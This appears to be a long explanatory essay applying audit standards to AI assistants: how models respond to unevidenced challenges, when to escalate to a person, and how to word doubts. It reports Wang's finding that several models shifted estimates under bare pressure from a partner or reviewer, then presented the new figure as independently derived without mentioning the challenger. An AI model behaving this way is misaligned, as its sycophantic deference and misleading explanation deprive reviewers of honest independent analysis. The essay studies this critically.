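Wang then gave AI models the junior auditor's role. Each model played a senior associate, a mid-ranking member of an audit team, at a firm auditing a fictional manufacturer. It had to estimate one of three amounts the company had set aside for future losses: customers who would not pay, stock that would not sell, or repairs under warranty. Wang paired each amount with both a small and a large gap between the company's figure and the audit team's expectation, making six cases. In one, the company had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, while the audit team expected between $1.9 million and $2 million.

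Eight models were tested in twelve settings, because some ran with different amounts of reasoning. The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and the Gemma and Qwen families, whose weights can be downloaded. Each setting produced 36 initial estimates. For each case, three estimates used only the managers' explanation and three also used supporting documents.

Wang measured the estimates on a scale from 0, the company's figure, to 100, the middle of the team's expected range. Without documents, the average estimate was between 83 and 100, depending on the setting. With documents, the averages fell by 9 to 70 points, so the models could change their estimates in response to evidence.

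The model then received a follow-up message saying that the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's finance chief considered its estimate too high or too low. The message gave no further information and asked the model to reconsider. As a control, other follow-ups politely asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate. About 430 of the 9,050 follow-ups analysed were these neutral requests.

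In nine of the twelve settings, the partner's challenge shifted the average estimate significantly more than the neutral request did. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's challenges each did so in seven settings, but only three of the colleague's seven results remain significant under a stricter test that accounts for the number of comparisons.

The client's finance chief had much less success. When the finance chief called their estimates too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet never lowered them. Claude Haiku did so in about a third of trials, and Qwen in about a quarter. The table gives the average change for six of the settings. The company's figures were all below the team's expectation, so a positive change is a move away from the client and towards caution.

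| Setting | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | Finance chief: "too high" | Finance chief: "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 | +16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | +30 | −12 | +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | −59 | +77 | +3 | +71 |

For the unpaid bills, a change of 20 points amounts to $220,000. An average change of that size, for no stated reason, is large for an auditor, whose estimate should depend on the evidence.

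The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost only towards caution. The others mostly moved whichever way the challenger pushed, except Qwen without reasoning, which lowered its estimate when pushed in either direction and also drifted under the neutral request. This difference didn't follow model size or the amount of reasoning. Opus behaved differently from Sonnet and Haiku, although Anthropic makes all three.

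Wang included the reviewer from another firm to test whether the models deferred to their own firm or to people with nothing to gain. The outside reviewer influenced the models at least as much as the colleague did, so having no stake in the result seems to matter more than belonging to the firm. Giving more weight to disinterested opinions is generally reasonable, but it is a weakness here because none of these people gave the models a reason.

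When the models changed an estimate, they usually derived the new figure from the case materials and did not mention the challenger. Someone who read only the final explanation would think the model had reached the figure by itself. When the models kept an estimate, they mostly said they had received no new evidence.

### Career hints

Some of the messages also hinted at a reward. Either the partner said that promotions were coming and the associate was the front runner, or the finance chief praised the associate's work and mentioned a job opening at the client. For comparison, Wang used messages of similar length that included an irrelevant remark, such as that a meeting had moved to Thursday.

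Across the twelve settings, the hints reduced movement in the challenger's direction by 5.8 points compared with the irrelevant remarks. With the hints, models escalated the matter to someone more senior 41 percentage points more often and named a threat to independence in their explanations 59 points more often. One explanation from Opus reads, "The remark about recruiting me is a self-interest threat to my independence".

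The hint of a job at the client accounts for much of this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models called it a threat in most of their explanations. Opus never called the promotion hint a threat, and Sonnet rarely did. The ethics code similarly has a section on employment with an audit client but none on promotion within the firm.

The drop in movement is less certain than the rise in escalation. Both hints also praised the model, and an early version of the comparison message, in which the partner approved of the file, reduced yielding by itself. Compared with that version, the hints significantly changed movement in only four settings.

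The experiment has other limits, most of which Wang acknowledges. It used one fictional client, and each challenger pushed only once. The cases had no correct answer, so the results can't show whether a move towards caution made an estimate better or worse. No human auditors took the same test, so any comparison with them is between experiments that used different methods.

It's also unclear which of these challengers an ordinary user resembles. The workshop's owner wants the van to be deductible, and so has a stake in the answer, as the finance chief did. But Wang's models were told who the finance chief was, while an assistant often has no information about what its user hopes to hear. A user who writes "I'm an accountant and I think that's wrong" may look more like the disinterested reviewer, whom many of the models followed.

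### Treating a challenge as a request for evidence

Wang proposes adding one instruction, which is to treat a challenge without evidence, whoever makes it, as a request for evidence and not as a reason to revise. Wang did not test this instruction and does not claim that it works.

Under this rule, if the owner replied "I'm sure you're wrong about the van", the assistant would recheck the tax rule, explain the basis for its answer, and ask why the owner disagrees. If the owner then mentioned that the van was leased, the assistant could change its answer because that would be a new fact. If the owner only repeated the objection more forcefully, the assistant would keep its answer.

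The rule should also protect doubts. An owner who writes "stop hedging and just confirm it" has asked for a different style of answer but given no reason to think the tax rule is more certain. The assistant can shorten its warning, but it should not change its estimate of the risk.

As a statement about probability, however, the rule is too strict, because a bare objection can be weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, and users object to 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the right ones. They object to 60 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so an answer they object to has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, up from 10 per cent. That increase justifies checking the answer again and perhaps adding a flag, but not switching to the user's answer. If users objected to right and wrong answers equally often, as people who dislike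 the answer might, the chance would stay at 10 per cent.

A developer could measure how often users who object turn out to be right, and have the assistant adjust its doubt once, by a corresponding amount. The assistant should still give way when it is wrong. Wang cites research in which suppressing sycophancy also made models worse at revising their answers when they should.

Challenges can also make a model too cautious if it only ever moves towards caution. If a reviewer always asks whether an estimate is too low, such a model will keep raising it, and the audit team will do unnecessary work. If a user keeps asking "what could be wrong with this?", such an assistant may keep adding doubts. Wang recommends that reviewers challenge estimates in both directions.

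### What regulators rely on

Audit regulators and professional bodies now publish guidance on AI tools, and much of it relies on a person reviewing the output. In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC asks reviewers to be sceptical and to watch for automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. It also mentions having AI agents review other agents' work. Wang reports that participants in the IAASB's technology discussions described human oversight as non-negotiable.

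*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) summarises a practice aid issued in October 2026 by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body. Under this guidance, auditors who use AI remain responsible for supervision, review and conclusions. The partner in charge has to understand the tools, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them correctly.

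People often argue that a person should review an AI tool's work because software cannot exercise judgment. Andrew Likierman of London Business School made this argument at a conference of the accountancy body ICAEW, according to its *Professional judgement in the age of AI* (2026). But this approach also assumes that the reviewer and the tool form their opinions separately. If a partner says that an estimate looks high and the model lowers it in response, the file contains the partner's opinion twice, once in the guise of the model's independent analysis. Two AI agents that review each other could come to agree in the same way.

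According to Wang, neither the FRC's guidance nor the IAASB's discussions cover how a tool responds when its reviewer disagrees with it. Wang suggests that firms test this before adopting a tool and after every update. Firms should also keep the whole exchange, including each challenge and override, so that a later reader can see whether the tool changed an estimate because of a new document or because the partner disliked the estimate.

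## Deciding when to hand a question to a person

More checking doesn't settle every doubt. When an auditor gets stuck, the standards call for escalation, which means passing the question to someone with more knowledge or authority. They set out who that person should be, but mostly leave how much doubt warrants escalation to judgment and each firm's policies. An AI assistant needs a clearer threshold because it could interrupt its user hundreds of times a day.

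### The auditor's route

Suppose a junior auditor at the furniture manufacturer finds several large December sales with delivery notes dated January. The junior tells a senior colleague, who tells the partner in charge. *ISA (UK) 220*, the FRC's UK version of the standard on managing audit quality, requires the partner to make sure that the team consults on difficult or contentious matters, inside the firm or outside it. The firm may also require the team to use in-house specialists, such as credit experts for estimates of bad loans. The partner must check that the person consulted agrees with the conclusion as the team understood it. If the team disagrees with its advisers or quality reviewer, the partner can't date the audit report until they resolve the disagreement.

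If the dates suggest fraud, the auditor also has to raise this with the company. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' copy of the international fraud standard, *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), advises going to managers at least one level above the people who seem to be involved. If a sales manager may have changed the dates, the auditor could ask the finance director. If the auditor suspects the finance director of fraud, they report it to the board and must discuss with the board what further work the audit needs.

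ISA 250 sets a similar route for suspected breaches of the law. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 250 (Revised)* requires an auditor who suspects managers or directors to report the matter to the next higher authority, such as the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts. If there is no higher authority, or the auditor doubts that it would act, the auditor considers taking legal advice. The small workshop's auditor would soon have to consider this, because the owner is both its management and its board.

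Auditors also talk to the board when they don't suspect anyone. IRBA's *ISA 260 (Revised)*, from South Africa's audit regulator, provides the general framework for this two-way communication. ICAEW's *Communication with those charged with governance* includes significant difficulties during the audit among the matters that auditors raise. In the UK, a separate standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 265* (2025), covers weaknesses in a company's controls. The MIA text explains that a significant weakness can exist even if the auditor has found no misstatement. If nothing prevents the manufacturer's sales staff from changing delivery dates, the auditor should tell the board, even if every date this year was right.

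The last step is to report to an authority outside the company. ISA 240 and ISA 250 both require the auditor to find out whether the law or ethics rules demand this. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 250 Section A (Revised June 2016)* (2016), which the FRC has since revised, was stricter for public-interest entities such as banks and listed companies. The auditor had to invite the company to investigate suspected irregularities and inform the authorities if the company didn't. In some cases, such as money laundering, the law may forbid the auditor to alert the company.

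### How far an assistant can follow it

An assistant can copy the early steps by consulting a stronger model or a specialist tool, then asking the user. In a workplace, it may also be able to reach whoever is responsible for the system. The auditors' habit of going above the people involved also suits an assistant. Suppose the assistant pays the workshop's bills, and an email from the timber supplier gives new bank details. The assistant should ask the owner, who can ring the supplier on a number they already have. Replying to the email to ask whether it is genuine would be useless, because a fraudster would say yes.

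The parallel with auditors does not extend to reporting to an outside authority. Auditors can have a legal duty to do this, but an assistant has none and is badly placed to take one on by analogy. Before reporting a fraud, an auditor has normally inspected records and questioned managers, and may have taken legal advice. An assistant may have seen only a few messages, and might not be able to tell a real fraud from a training exercise. Its last step is usually to tell the user what is wrong and decline to continue, much as an auditor may withdraw from an audit in exceptional circumstances.

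### When asking is worth the cost

Most of an assistant's questions are about ordinary mistakes, and for those the decision comes down to cost. Suppose that asking costs *c*, an error that nobody catches costs *w*, and the assistant has a probability *p* of being right. If it asks, the cost is *c*. If it acts, the cost is nothing when it is right and *w* when it is wrong, which averages (1 − *p*) × *w*. Acting is cheaper if (1 − *p*) × *w* is less than *c*, which rearranges to:

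*p* > 1 − *c*/*w*

Suppose the workshop's owner needs 10 minutes to answer a question about an invoice, and 40 minutes to repair the books if the assistant files it wrongly. The confidence threshold for acting without asking is 1 − 10/40, or 75 per cent. At 80 per cent confidence, repairs would take an average of 0.2 × 40 = 8 minutes, less than the 10 minutes needed to answer, so the assistant should act. At 70 per cent, repairs would take an average of 12 minutes, so it should ask. If a mistake would take 1,000 minutes to repair, the threshold rises to 99 per cent.

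This rule uses the same kind of arithmetic as the rule for flags, but a question is usually a greater burden than a flag because the work has to wait for the answer. The rule assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the assistant knows how much of a burden both the question and the repair would be. If asking would be a greater burden than the repair, the assistant should never ask.

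DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold gives a lower average loss if the assistant's confidence is calibrated. They also prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the loss. If the assistant reports 80 per cent when the true figure is 70, it acts and loses 12 minutes on average, when asking would have taken 10. If it reports 70 when the true figure is 80, it spends 10 minutes asking, when acting would have lost 8 on average.

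### Where models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then measured the point at which eight models hand a question to a person, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks came from large sets of recorded human decisions. The models had to predict whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A right answer therefore meant matching what people did, which for loans and comments may differ from what they should have done.

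Each model made a prediction, saw it again, and chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. In most runs the prompt included a clue about accuracy, such as a statement that the lender had approved 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied this figure to find the accuracy at which a model passed half of its decisions to a person, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

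The thresholds ran from 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini to more than 100 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100 per cent means that, on the fitted line, the model would hand over more than half of its decisions even if its predictions were always right. Model size did not explain the differences. The larger Qwen model had a threshold 25 points higher than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano.

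None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts in these runs did not state what would be lost by making a mistake or by asking. With the owner's figures, each extreme would waste time. A model that acts at 60 per cent accuracy loses the owner 16 minutes on average, when asking would take 10. A model that asks even at 95 per cent accuracy uses 10 minutes of the owner's time to avoid an average loss of 2. A business that switched models could get either result without changing its instructions.

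The researchers also estimated how accurate each model believed it was. They removed the clue, measured how often the model still passed decisions on, and found the stated accuracy that had earlier produced the same rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy was 80 per cent overall, close to the real figure of 78, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

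These self-estimates are indirect. The method assumes that a model's own belief affects its decision in the same way as a figure in the prompt, and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose. A fifth set of decisions, on whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, suggests that the subject also affects whether models escalate. The six models tested on these dilemmas escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of them, and the clue made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider this appropriate because the dilemmas have no objectively correct answer.

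### Telling a model what mistakes cost

The obvious remedy is to tell the model the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that acting on a wrong answer cost four times as much as passing the decision on, which gives the same 75 per cent threshold as the owner's invoices. They then counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and asking, given the accuracy stated in the clue.

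| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and extra reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen gained little from either change alone. More reasoning improved its predictions, but it also kept more decisions for itself, including some it should have handed to a person. Adding the costs gave it a reason to ask, and the reasoning helped it work out when. GPT-5-mini gained from each change separately, possibly because OpenAI doesn't let users switch its reasoning off completely. The reasoning runs used only 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so their figures are less precise.

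Training worked even better. The researchers trained the small Qwen model on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the clue, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of asking. When the costs were worded as in training, the model made the right choice 100 per cent of the time on all four kinds of decision, including the film ratings, which it had not trained on.

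When the researchers removed the clue, the score fell to about 84 per cent on the two sets of decisions they retested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and its guesses were too optimistic.

Even 84 per cent overstates how well the trained model chooses between acting and asking. The test used cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50, which give thresholds of 50, 75, 87.5, 90, 95 and 98 per cent. A model that always guessed its accuracy was 80 per cent would act at the two lowest ratios and ask at the others in every case. That would usually be right at the extremes, where the real accuracy hardly affects the choice. At the 4-to-1 ratio, where accuracy matters most, the trained model was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time.

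The training therefore taught the model to use an estimate of its accuracy, but not to make one. This limits the training's value in ordinary use, because a question about deducting a van doesn't come with an estimate of how often the assistant gets such questions right. For repetitive work, the estimate can come from past corrections. If the owner corrected 6 of the last 100 timber invoices that the assistant filed and 30 of the last 100 repair bills, the software can put 94 and 70 per cent in the prompt. The assistant would then file the timber invoices and ask about the repair bills. For one-off questions there may be no such record, so the assistant has to use its own less reliable estimate.

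### Asking partway through a long task

As the assistant works through a long task, it learns more about its chance of success. Suppose it is sorting a year of the workshop's invoices and starts with an 80 per cent chance of getting the whole job right, or odds of 4 to 1. Halfway through, its totals don't match the bank statement. If such mismatches are three times as common in jobs that end badly, the odds fall to 4 to 3, or 57 per cent. Its work then passes a later check. If passing is twice as common in jobs that end well, the odds rise to 8 to 3, or 73 per cent.

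*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) uses this kind of Bayesian updating to decide when a small model should hand a task to a stronger one. The small model estimates its chance of success after each piece of text it writes, using signs such as how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words. It hands over the task if the estimate falls too low. The same reasoning applies to handing a task to a person.

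The simplest version of the rule compares asking now with finishing alone:

ask if *p* < *q* − *c*/*w* + *k*/*w*

In this formula, *q* is the chance that the assistant gets it right and *k* is the work still to do, expressed as an equivalent number of minutes. With the owner's 10 and 40 minutes, and an owner who is right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold at the end of the job is 0.9 − 0.25, or 65 per cent. If work equivalent to 4 minutes remains, the threshold rises to 75 per cent, because asking now can save the assistant from doing that work on a job that may fail. An assistant with a 73 per cent chance of being right should therefore ask if it still has that work to do, but not if it has finished.

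This version leaves out what the assistant might learn by carrying on. In Shaikh's simulation it handed over 68 per cent of tasks, most of them at the first step, and 93.4 per cent of final answers were right. A fuller rule, which also counts the value of the next piece of evidence, handed over only 40 per cent, got 96.0 per cent right and cost less. When another step costs little, it is worth looking at a little more evidence before interrupting anyone. In one of Shaikh's examples, though, another step costs more than asking, so the model should ask at once.

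Some steps, such as sending a payment, are also hard to undo. Auditors can't date their report until they have resolved any disagreement, but they may continue other work in the meantime. Similarly, an assistant could hold the payment until the owner replies and carry on with the sorting while it waits.

Shaikh also ran a small test with real models on 257 programming tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3 per cent and the larger one 80.9 per cent. With a fixed threshold, the small model handed over 37 per cent of tasks, on average 29 per cent of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7 per cent. Together they generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone, because the small model abandoned tasks that were going badly. The token count overstates the saving, since each token from a larger model costs more.

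The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong. A person may likewise struggle with the questions that are hardest for an assistant, so the assistant's rule should use a lower *q* for those questions.

Early in the work, the small model's estimates correctly ranked a task that would succeed against one that would fail about half the time, no better than chance. By the end, they did so 76 per cent of the time. An assistant that asks for help early therefore has to make that decision while its estimates are least accurate.

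### Doubts that stay hidden

No threshold helps if the model is confidently wrong. When Shaikh gave 30 per cent of the simulation's failing tasks the same signs as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, and the small model asked for help in 37 per cent of tasks instead of 47. Someone who saw only the number of questions might have thought the model was improving.

Auditors keep fewer doubts hidden by setting a low bar for reporting them to managers. Under the MIA text, an auditor who finds a minor theft by a junior employee should tell the appropriate manager as soon as practicable, although the board doesn't usually need to know. An assistant could similarly log every doubt and interrupt the owner only for those that pass the cost rule. The owner or an accountant could then check a few logged doubts each month to see whether the assistant should have asked about them.

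### Questions that nobody reads

An assistant that asks about everything wastes its user's time, even if the user reads every question. Suppose it files 1,000 invoices and has a 90 per cent chance of being right about each. Asking about all of them would take 10,000 minutes of the user's time. If it never asked, the user would spend 4,000 minutes repairing 100 mistakes. Four of the eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested had thresholds of 91 per cent or more, so by default they would probably ask about most of these invoices.

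The owner won't read 1,000 questions with equal care, and may start approving them without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about possible drug errors. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right.

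The number of alerts seems to matter as well. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. People tired of an assistant's questions would probably approve carelessly, rather than dismiss the questions as clinicians dismiss alerts, because "yes" is the easy answer to most of them.

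The cost rule can account for errors the person misses. If the person catches only a share *r* of the errors, asking avoids only that share of the repairs, and the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*r* × *w*). For an owner who spends 10 minutes on each question but catches half the errors, the threshold falls from 75 to 50 per cent. At 70 per cent confidence, asking now takes 10 minutes plus an average of 6 for missed errors, compared with an average of 12 for acting. Needless questions can therefore make useful ones less valuable if they lead the owner to read less carefully.

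An assistant shouldn't use the formula to justify no longer asking about expensive mistakes. If nobody reads its questions, it is better to send fewer of them. The MIA text suggests that auditors and boards should agree early in the audit on what the auditor will report. An owner could likewise tell the assistant at the start to ask about any payment over £500 or to a new account, and to save smaller questions for a weekly list.

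The assistant could also borrow the rule that an auditor and the person consulted must agree on the conclusion. An owner can say yes to "Shall I continue?" without knowing what the assistant plans to do. If the assistant instead asks whether the van is leased or bought, the owner has to supply a fact, and the assistant can state the resulting tax treatment before it files anything.

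## Wording the doubt so that the reader can use it

An assistant can settle some of its doubts by asking a person, but others are still open when it has to answer, and the reader can learn about those only from the wording. Auditors use set phrases for this, so a bank reading the workshop's accounts can tell from the auditor's report whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and whether the problem affects one item or most of the accounts.

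### The four audit opinions

An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no material misstatement left in the accounts gives a clean opinion. Otherwise the auditor follows the IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, and chooses an opinion based on the kind of problem and how widely it affects the accounts.

| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
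|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is pervasive if it goes beyond particular items, if it is confined to items that make up a large part of the accounts, or if it concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the accounts. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, kept this definition in *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026). The definition contains no percentage, so the auditor has to judge whether a problem is pervasive.

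If the haulage firm's receipt shows that the hotel's furniture left the workshop in January, and the owner refuses to move the sale, the auditor gives a qualified opinion that the accounts are right "except for the effects of" the early sale. If the haulage firm has closed and no receipt survives, the opinion is still qualified, but the wording becomes "except for the possible effects of". If the owner invented half of the year's sales, the auditor gives an adverse opinion that the accounts do not give a true and fair view. If a fire destroyed the sales records, the auditor disclaims an opinion. The report may then state only that the company engaged the auditor to audit the accounts, because the auditor could not finish the job.

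The auditor also has to explain the problem. If an amount is wrong, the auditor must state the size of the error where practicable. The bank would learn that the workshop's profit is £12,000 too high, and could work out that the true figure is below the limit in the loan agreement. If evidence is missing, the auditor must say why. A failed check doesn't count as missing evidence if another check can replace it.

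### The same opinions in an assistant's reply

The workshop's owner shows an assistant a five-year cost estimate for the new van and asks whether it is fit to send to the bank. The estimate lists £24,000 for the van, £15,000 for fuel, £3,000 for servicing and £1,500 for insurance, less £8,000 from selling the van at the end, for a total of £35,500. The table gives replies for five things the assistant might find.

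| Opinion | What the assistant found | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Quotes and bills support every figure | "The estimate is sound. I checked each figure against your quotes and bills, and the total adds up." |
| Qualified, for an error | The insurance covers only one year | "The estimate is sound except for the insurance. Five years would cost £7,500, so the total should be £41,500." |
| Qualified, for lack of evidence | Nothing supports the resale value | "The estimate is sound, except that I couldn't check the £8,000 resale value. A dealer's price for a similar five-year-old van would settle it." |
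| Adverse | The figures are for a smaller van | "Don't send this. The price, fuel, insurance and resale value are all for the smaller model." |
| Disclaimer | The owner supplied no quotes or bills | "I can't say whether this is right, because I have nothing to check the figures against. If you send the quotes, I can." |

The replies that report an error suit an assistant that is checking someone else's work or correcting its own earlier answer. If it finds an error in its own draft, it should fix the error before the user sees it, so most flags on a new answer will be about missing evidence.

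An assistant can also depart from one of the auditors' rules. Under ISA 705, an auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer may not add a clean opinion on part of the accounts, because the two would contradict each other. The van's owner may still want to know that the servicing figure is usable, and the assistant can say so as long as it first makes clear that the estimate as a whole is wrong.

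### Keeping "wrong" apart from "unchecked"

Suppose the estimate has both confined problems, and the assistant writes that "the insurance and resale figures may be inaccurate". The owner can't tell from this that the insurance figure only needs correcting, while the resale value needs a call to a dealer.

The merged wording also hides how likely each claim is to be wrong. Suppose an assistant says that 100 claims "may be inaccurate". It has found a definite error in 20 of them and could not check the other 80. If a tenth of the unchecked claims are wrong, 28 of the 100 are wrong. A reader who learns this from experience will give every flagged claim a 28 per cent chance of being wrong, which is far too low for the 20 known errors and nearly three times too high for the 80 unchecked claims. With separate wordings, the reader could correct the 20 and decide whether the other 80 were worth checking.

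The opposite mistake, treating a lack of evidence as proof that something doesn't exist, can do as much harm. If the owner asks about a grant for electric vans and the assistant's search finds nothing, the owner could miss out on a grant if the assistant says "There isn't one" instead of the accurate "I couldn't find one".

Auditors' wording is an imperfect guide for AI assistants. A qualified opinion has the same heading whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and only the word "possible" distinguishes the two in the opinion itself. A banker may know to look for that word, but most of an assistant's users wouldn't. An assistant can make the difference clearer by saying "This is wrong" or "I couldn't check this".

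A useful flag names the doubtful claim, the reason for the doubt, and what would settle it. The claim has to be specific because a long answer can be sound apart from one step. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, point out that a single confidence score for a whole chain of reasoning can't show which step is weak. ISA 705 has equivalents for the claim and the reason, but not for what would settle the doubt. Auditors need that part less, because they have already looked for other evidence and a bank can't audit the workshop itself. An assistant's user can often check the claim, for example by ringing a dealer or opening a drawer.

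### How much checking stands behind a clean answer

An answer that reports no problems can follow thorough checks or a quick read. Accountants distinguish the two by level of assurance. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines two levels for work other than audits and reviews of past accounts, such as checking a company's emissions report. Reasonable assurance, the level an audit provides, leads to a direct opinion. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts more risk, and states only whether anything "has come to the practitioner's attention" that suggests a material misstatement.

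For the van, reasonable assurance would be "the total is right", and limited assurance would be "I read through the estimate and noticed nothing wrong, but I didn't compare it with your quotes". The second reply is honest only if the assistant states what it did. The standard also requires limited assurance to raise the reader's confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential", so a glance at the total would not qualify.

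*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI companies, proposing four levels of assurance for outside checks on developers' safety claims. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company says. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception. The paper also recommends that findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions stop being true. The proposal doesn't cover chatbots' answers, but this recommendation would suit them. An assistant could write that its figure for the van is good until the dealer's quote expires.

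Listed companies' audit reports also describe "key audit matters", the issues that mattered most in that year's audit. Auditors choose these under ISA 701, which the IAASB published with its *ISA 700 (Revised), Forming an Opinion and Reporting on Financial Statements*. They start with the matters discussed with the board, narrow them to those that needed significant attention, and pick the most important. For each, the report explains why it mattered and how the auditor dealt with it.

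A key audit matter is a difficulty that the auditor has resolved. If the problem is still open and requires a qualified opinion, the auditor may not report it as a key audit matter instead, which would make it look less serious. An assistant might write, "The fuel cost took the most judgment. I assumed 12,000 miles a year, based on your last three years of receipts." This tells the owner which assumption to change if the workshop is about to take on more deliveries. The note would be misleading if the assistant had never seen the receipts.

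### How standard wording loses its meaning

Key audit matters were meant to make reports more informative, but ISA 701 anticipates that they could become "overly standardized and less useful over time". It recommends tying each one to the company's own circumstances, especially if the same matter comes up every year. It also warns against long lists, since key audit matters are supposed to be only the most significant ones.

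Even specific descriptions may tell readers little that is new. The accounting researchers Clive Lennox, Jaime Schmidt and Anne Thompson studied the longer audit reports that British listed companies began to publish in 2013. They found no sign that investors learned much from the risks described, largely because the companies had already disclosed most of those risks. The descriptions can still be useful to someone who reads nothing else, as is true of many people who use an assistant.

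A warning can also help its writer more than its reader. In a 2016 experiment, Kelsey Brasel and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge an auditor who had missed a fraud. The jurors were less inclined to hold the auditor liable if the report had mentioned a related difficulty and the fraud was otherwise hard to foresee. An auditor who wanted protection would therefore have a reason to mention more difficulties, even ones investors could not use.

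AI companies have a similar incentive to attach a notice to every answer saying that AI can make mistakes. The notice is true, and it may teach a new user something. But because it appears on every answer, it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that some users may stop seeing repeated notices, while others may take them as a sign of openness and trust the system more.

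### The expectation gap

Readers often think an audit assures them of more than it does, for instance that a clean opinion means there is no fraud. Accountants call this the expectation gap. To narrow it, the specimen reports in ISA 700 state that reasonable assurance "is not a guarantee" that an audit will always find a material misstatement. The standard also lets auditors move a fuller description of their duties to an appendix or, where national rules allow, to a website, where presumably fewer people will read it.

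In 1993 the New Zealand researcher Brenda Porter divided the audit expectation gap by cause. Some of it comes from readers who expect more than auditors could reasonably deliver. The rest comes from standards that require too little and from auditors who don't meet them. Better wording can only correct the readers' misunderstanding. If an assistant claims to have checked a figure that it didn't check, the developer has to change what the assistant does.

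Assistants have an expectation gap too. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about confidence labels on a chatbot's answers. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. One believed that high confidence meant the system had double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

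Another said they would be very angry if a high-confidence answer turned out wrong, and would probably stop using AI. One of the designs in the interviews showed high confidence as 85 per cent. If that figure were calibrated, 15 in 100 such answers would be wrong, and users who reacted this way would soon give up on a system whose stated confidence was accurate. The group was too small to show how common each reading is, but the interviews do show that some users need an explanation of what "85 per cent confident" means.

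### What readers do with an assistant's doubts

An early experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) compared first-person and impersonal hedges. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, and that an impersonal version beginning "there is an uncertainty" worked less well. Researchers have since varied other features. *U-Lens* (2026) lists how strongly a hedge expresses doubt, whose point of view it takes and how much text it covers.

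In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's doubt reaches its readers. Across several experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities. When one answer was right and another wrong, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50.

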